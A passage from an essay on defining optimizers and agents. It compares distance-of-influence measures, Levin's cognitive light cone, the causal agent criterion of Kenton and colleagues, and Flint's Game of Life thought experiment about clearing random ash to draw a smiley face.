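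Giving that answer means accepting that an agent can exist without reach. It also means assuming that an agent with only nearby goals has only nearby effects, which is doubtful. Someone who wants only a warm living room may overload the chimney and burn down the street, which matters to the neighbours even if it was unintended.

The third step of the argument is too strong, because unaimed influence can also matter a great deal at a distance. But only aimed influence is likely to persist when someone tries to block it. An arsonist, for example, will look for a way around a firebreak that would stop an accidental fire.

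### Reach without a goal

Leon Lang imagined a laser that sends the text of the Bible into space. The beam may never hit anything, but it preserves a lot of information over an enormous distance. Lang guessed that this counts as optimizing something, because the beam carries its content into its own future state.

His guess came from a summary of Wentworth's post that equates a large amount of information at a distance with optimization. But either can occur without the other, as with the planner who always says Saturday and the one who tosses a coin. A laser that always sends the same text optimizes the distant light, compared with random flashes, without conveying any choice.

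Such a laser pushes distant light into a particular pattern, so it passes a test based only on bits and distance. But if a cloud of dust absorbs half the text, the laser doesn't send that half again. A person determined to get the text to a distant listener might notice the loss and send the missing half again. That person is optimizing what the listener receives, and the laser is one of the layers between them.

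Reach can also be hard to see in a capable agent. Adam Shimi had worried about agents that are incompetent or poorly understood, but opposition can hide an agent's reach too. In a tug-of-war between two equally strong teams, the rope hardly moves, so someone watching only the rope may conclude that nobody is influencing it. If one team let go, the rope would move several metres. That comparison reveals the team's influence, but few distant outcomes allow such a clean experiment. An agent waiting for an opportunity shows no influence either, though its empowerment may be high. Failing to find reach is therefore only weak evidence that something has no distant goal.

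### Distance or share of the environment

David Johnston agreed with Wentworth about which optimizers are interesting but described them as systems that affect "big pieces of the environment", meaning big relative to the agent. Wentworth's measure isn't relative to the agent's size, because the information lost over a given distance doesn't depend on the size of the sender. Johnston thought size mattered mainly because it bears on how likely such an agent is to arise.

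The two measures can rank systems differently. A planner who persuades a friend on another continent to move one chair has reached far but changed very little. A pair of beavers that dams a stream may flood an area thousands of times larger than their lodge without affecting anything a few valleys away. The beavers seem the better example of a system that reshapes the wider world, and they rank higher on Johnston's measure.

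Counting the share of the environment that changes, though, would rank a single breath very high, because a breath eventually alters the path of nearly every air molecule on Earth. The measure has to leave out such details. Johnston acknowledged that his approach needs a distinction between microscopic and large-scale states, which Wentworth's approach gets from the Telephone Theorem.

It therefore makes sense to use distance first to find which effects last in a predictable form, and then ask how much of the distant world those effects determine. The second step depends on how an observer lists the parts of the world. For example, the beavers look important if the observer counts square metres but almost irrelevant if the observer counts bank balances.

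### The cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin ranks agents by their goals instead of their effects. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines an individual's boundary as the most distant set of events, in space and time, that the individual can measure and tries to regulate. Levin calls the region inside this boundary a cognitive light cone and plots it on a chart of space against time.

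A tick has a tiny cone, because it senses and acts on only what is next to it and has little memory. A dog remembers much more, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about what happens several miles away or in two weeks. A human can remember events from most of a century, plan for decades ahead and try to influence the whole planet. Even a bacterium's cone includes a little of the past, because delays in its response to chemicals act as a kind of memory and help it swim in the right direction.

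Levin applies the same idea to parts of the body. If experimenters put a tadpole's facial organs in the wrong places, the organs take unusual paths and still form a largely normal frog face. If they graft a salamander's tail onto its side, the tail slowly turns into a limb. Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires this kind of robustness, and the target here is much larger than a cell. The cells together stop growing when the limb is complete, although no single cell has a limb length to maintain.

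On this account, cancer occurs when a cell's cone shrinks. A cell that loses its electrical connections with its neighbours stops working to maintain an organ for decades and works for itself, and it may kill the body it lives in within a year. Levin reports that changing the voltage of one group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles made pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer. Changing voltages in the opposite direction prevented human cancer genes from producing tumours. These experiments are good evidence that electrical communication matters, but they support the claim about goals less directly, since someone could explain the same results without saying that a cell has a goal.

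Levin has kept the central idea since 2019. *Bioelectric networks* (2023) describes how competent parts can combine into intelligences that "expand the scale of their possible goals". In an interview with Thought Economics, he defined the light cone more briefly as the size of the biggest goal one can pursue.

The scale of a system's goals can differ from the scale of its influence. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the fate of the Sun billions of years from now, though they have so far had practically no influence on it. A cancer cell, by contrast, has smaller goals than a healthy cell but can affect the whole body far more. Knowing a system's goals helps predict what it will defend, but predicting what it will change also requires knowing its reach.

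One advantage of Levin's scheme over a search for *the* optimizer is that it allows light cones to overlap. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs and their cells can each have their own goals, which may conflict. But the scheme doesn't yet provide a measurement. Levin calls it semi-quantitative and says that identifying an unfamiliar system's goals takes difficult experiments. The cones also have different shapes, so two agents can't always be ranked. For example, one might remember more while the other plans further ahead.

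### Acting differently when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a criterion that doesn't mention distance, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

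They also give an example with a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. This switch is evidence that the mouse chose its direction because of the result.

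Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They treat each rule in a causal graph, such as how slippery the ice is, as a variable. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks whether any others change in response. A further test distinguishes ends from means. If the cheese turns up at random wherever the mouse goes, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese.

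The procedure provably identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents know about each change and respond in the best possible way. It can wrongly count two agents who share a goal as one, as it would with the two party hosts who each order a dish.

The criterion helps with a case Wentworth left open, in which a person presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. Suppose the person feels the rock each evening and, if it is cold, presses the left-hand of two buttons, which turns on the heating in a distant greenhouse. The right-hand button turns on a fan. Someone then swaps the wires and tells the person. The rock doesn't change. If the person now presses the right-hand button when the rock is cold, the person is steering the greenhouse's temperature and using the rock as a thermometer. If the person keeps pressing the left-hand button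 because a rule requires it, the rock's temperature still affects the greenhouse, but neither the person nor the rock is steering it. Whoever wrote the rule may be steering it.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error, because these programs stop adapting once training ends.

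By the same reasoning, many bacteria would not count as agents on their own. If a chemical that used to signal food began to signal poison, a bacterium with a fixed response would still swim toward it. Natural selection might change the response over many generations, so the agent would be the bacterium together with its evolution. Wentworth counts the bacterium because it steers its own future. The two accounts disagree because they require different kinds of flexibility. A thermostat and a bacterium cope with changes in the *state* of the world, such as a cold draught or a patch without food, but not with changes in what their actions do.

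The causal criterion doesn't measure how far influence reaches. The mouse is an agent although its cheese is one square away. The criterion can also make a goal look closer than it is. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the variable an agent cares about, the procedure labels that variable's causes as goals instead. Without the cheese in the model, the mouse seems to care about which square it is on. Similarly, if a model of the party stops at the caterer's order book, the planner seems to want an entry in that book. An observer has to include distant variables in the model to discover that an agent has a distant goal.

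### A test in the Game of Life

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021) uses a thought experiment to ask whether a system with reach must be an agent. The experiment takes place in a simulated world of square cells, each of which is either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. These rules are enough to build a computer that can run any program.

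In one thought experiment, a board has 10³⁰ rows and columns. A designer chooses the starting state of a square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on each side, which makes up one part in 10²⁰ of the board. The rest of the board starts at random, and the designer can't see it. The question is whether the designer can choose the corner so that the whole board resembles a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

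No pattern in the corner can succeed on every board. The commenter Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern turned upside down, with nothing in between. The board would then stay symmetrical forever, so it could never form a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint therefore revised the question to require success on at least 99 percent of random boards.

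The target also has to be simple, and the result can match it only approximately. The corner has 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ possible starting states, while the board has 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ possible final states. The designer can therefore determine at most 10⁴⁰ bits of the result, or one bit for every 10²⁰ cells, which is plenty to draw a face but far too little to choose the state of every cell.

One way to succeed might be to build an artificial intelligence in the corner that explores the board, learns what is there and rearranges it. Flint conjectured, in his "AI hypothesis", that any pattern that takes control of a region much larger than itself does so through recognizable perception, cognition and action. To exclude explosions, he required that such patterns be able to produce any simple shape. If the hypothesis is true, this kind of reach is sufficient for agency.

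#### Can it be done?

Drawing the face would be fairly easy on an empty board. A machine could crawl along the edges and place each dot by firing gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally. On a random board, the hard part is clearing a space to draw in.

Oscar Cunningham discussed the problem with other Life hobbyists and reported that they expected the random region to settle quickly into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. They didn't expect it to contain rival intelligences. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place, so it is likely to appear somewhere on a board with 10⁶⁰ places only if it has at most about log₂ 10⁶⁰ ≈ 199 cells. Any pattern that fits in a 14 by 14 square probably appears somewhere, but such a pattern is almost certainly too small to do anything clever.

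Ash is still hard to remove. Cunningham fired gliders into it along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more than it created, but a "stalagmite" of ash grew instead. Another commenter had seen the same thing in a similar experiment. Removing a piece of ash can also release a stream of gliders it had been absorbing. Most machines in Life are so delicate that changing almost any cell breaks them.

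A machine also can't detect a glider in time to build a defence in front of it, because no signal crosses empty space faster than a glider. Flint replied that light travels much faster than signals in a brain, yet animals cope because they are enormous compared with a photon and can respond to large numbers of photons together. A machine in Life might likewise have to be very large.

It doesn't have to be perfect. A participant in *Life inside the game of life*, a hobbyists' discussion, thought that a foolproof way to clear ash was very unlikely, but that a machine that copies itself only has to fail less than half the time. Suppose each machine tries to make two copies and then stops working. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, a machine leaves 1.2 working copies on average, so the population can grow. The chance x that the descendants of one machine eventually die out satisfies

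x = (0.4 + 0.6x)²,

which gives x ≈ 0.44. If the designer starts with ten machines that succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all die out is about 0.03 percent. Getting the survivors to draw a face instead of just spreading is a separate problem.

Later experiments made the hobbyists more optimistic. Dave Greene reported that by October 2021 it looked much more likely than it had a year earlier that a machine could clear random ash from a region, though nobody had fully proved it. He thought that such a machine could well allow a very slow constructor to draw the face more than 99 percent of the time.

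#### Does it take intelligence?

If Greene is right, the constructor may not need to be intelligent. The commenter itaibn0 argued that random ash looks much the same everywhere, so a strategy that clears one part of the board should clear the rest. Designing that strategy might take great intelligence, but the constructor could then follow a fixed list of instructions. Another commenter outlined a plan based on walls, ships and repeated bombardment, and compared it to the scripted opponents in computer games.

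Flint answered that matter in our universe is also spread roughly evenly, but reshaping it seems to require something like an artificial intelligence. itaibn0 replied that our universe is even only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and itaibn0 argued that intelligence is useful because it can deal with such variety. itaibn0's position seems stronger, because a settled field of ash has small objects and large-scale uniformity but little in between, so a machine there would gain little from learning anything new.

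In a related dispute, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Flint's grouping of trees and bacteria with humans and future AI systems. Flint had grouped them because they all start small and can reshape large regions, whereas armchairs and Mars rovers can't. Ngo said that only some members of this group are intelligent, and he thought Flint was using the word "AI" in a very unusual way. Flint's own requirement that a pattern be able to produce any simple shape also makes trees a doubtful example, because they can cover a continent only with forest.

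#### Worlds that never forget

The Game of Life may make the task unrealistically easy because many different boards can lead to the same next board. Our physics, by contrast, is reversible at the microscopic level. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that in a reversible world the task must be impossible on average, and could be done only if the surroundings were special in some way, such as being mostly empty.

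A short calculation shows how strict this limit is. If the rules are reversible, different boards always lead to different boards, so a board that starts completely at random is equally likely to be in any state at every later step. Let q be the fraction of all possible boards that count as a smiley face. A completely random start then produces a face with probability q. The designer's corner appears by chance in one random start out of 2 to the power 10⁴⁰, so

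P(face given the designer's corner) ≤ q × 2^(10⁴⁰).

Even for a faint face, with 60 percent of cells on inside its lines and 40 percent on everywhere else, q is about 2^(−0.03 × 10⁶⁰). This puts the bound so close to zero that no design could work. The corner has only enough bits to produce a face that differs from its background by roughly one cell in ten billion.

This limit applies to any pattern, however intelligent, because it comes from the uncertainty in the rest of the board. Another commenter, Ben, described the same problem in terms of fuel. The uncertainty an agent removes has to go somewhere, so the agent needs a supply of material that is already orderly. People get theirs from sunlight and food, which are far from random. An agent's reach therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities, and the same machine might fill one world with smiley faces and have no noticeable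 effect on another.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A system can be an agent without reach. Kenton and colleagues' mouse, for example, is an agent even if eating the cheese affects nothing beyond the three squares. Reshaping the wider world does require reach, but almost by definition, because a system can't change distant things without affecting them.

Reach isn't sufficient for agency either. The laser beam has reach but steers only its own light, and a system with both reach and robustness still may not be an agent. A fixed program that clears ash could succeed on 99 percent of random boards but fail if someone changed one rule of the game, because it would follow the same instructions. On the causal criterion, the agent would be the program together with its designer. But even if the designer were long gone, the program would be as dangerous to anything living in the ash as an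 agent with the same target.
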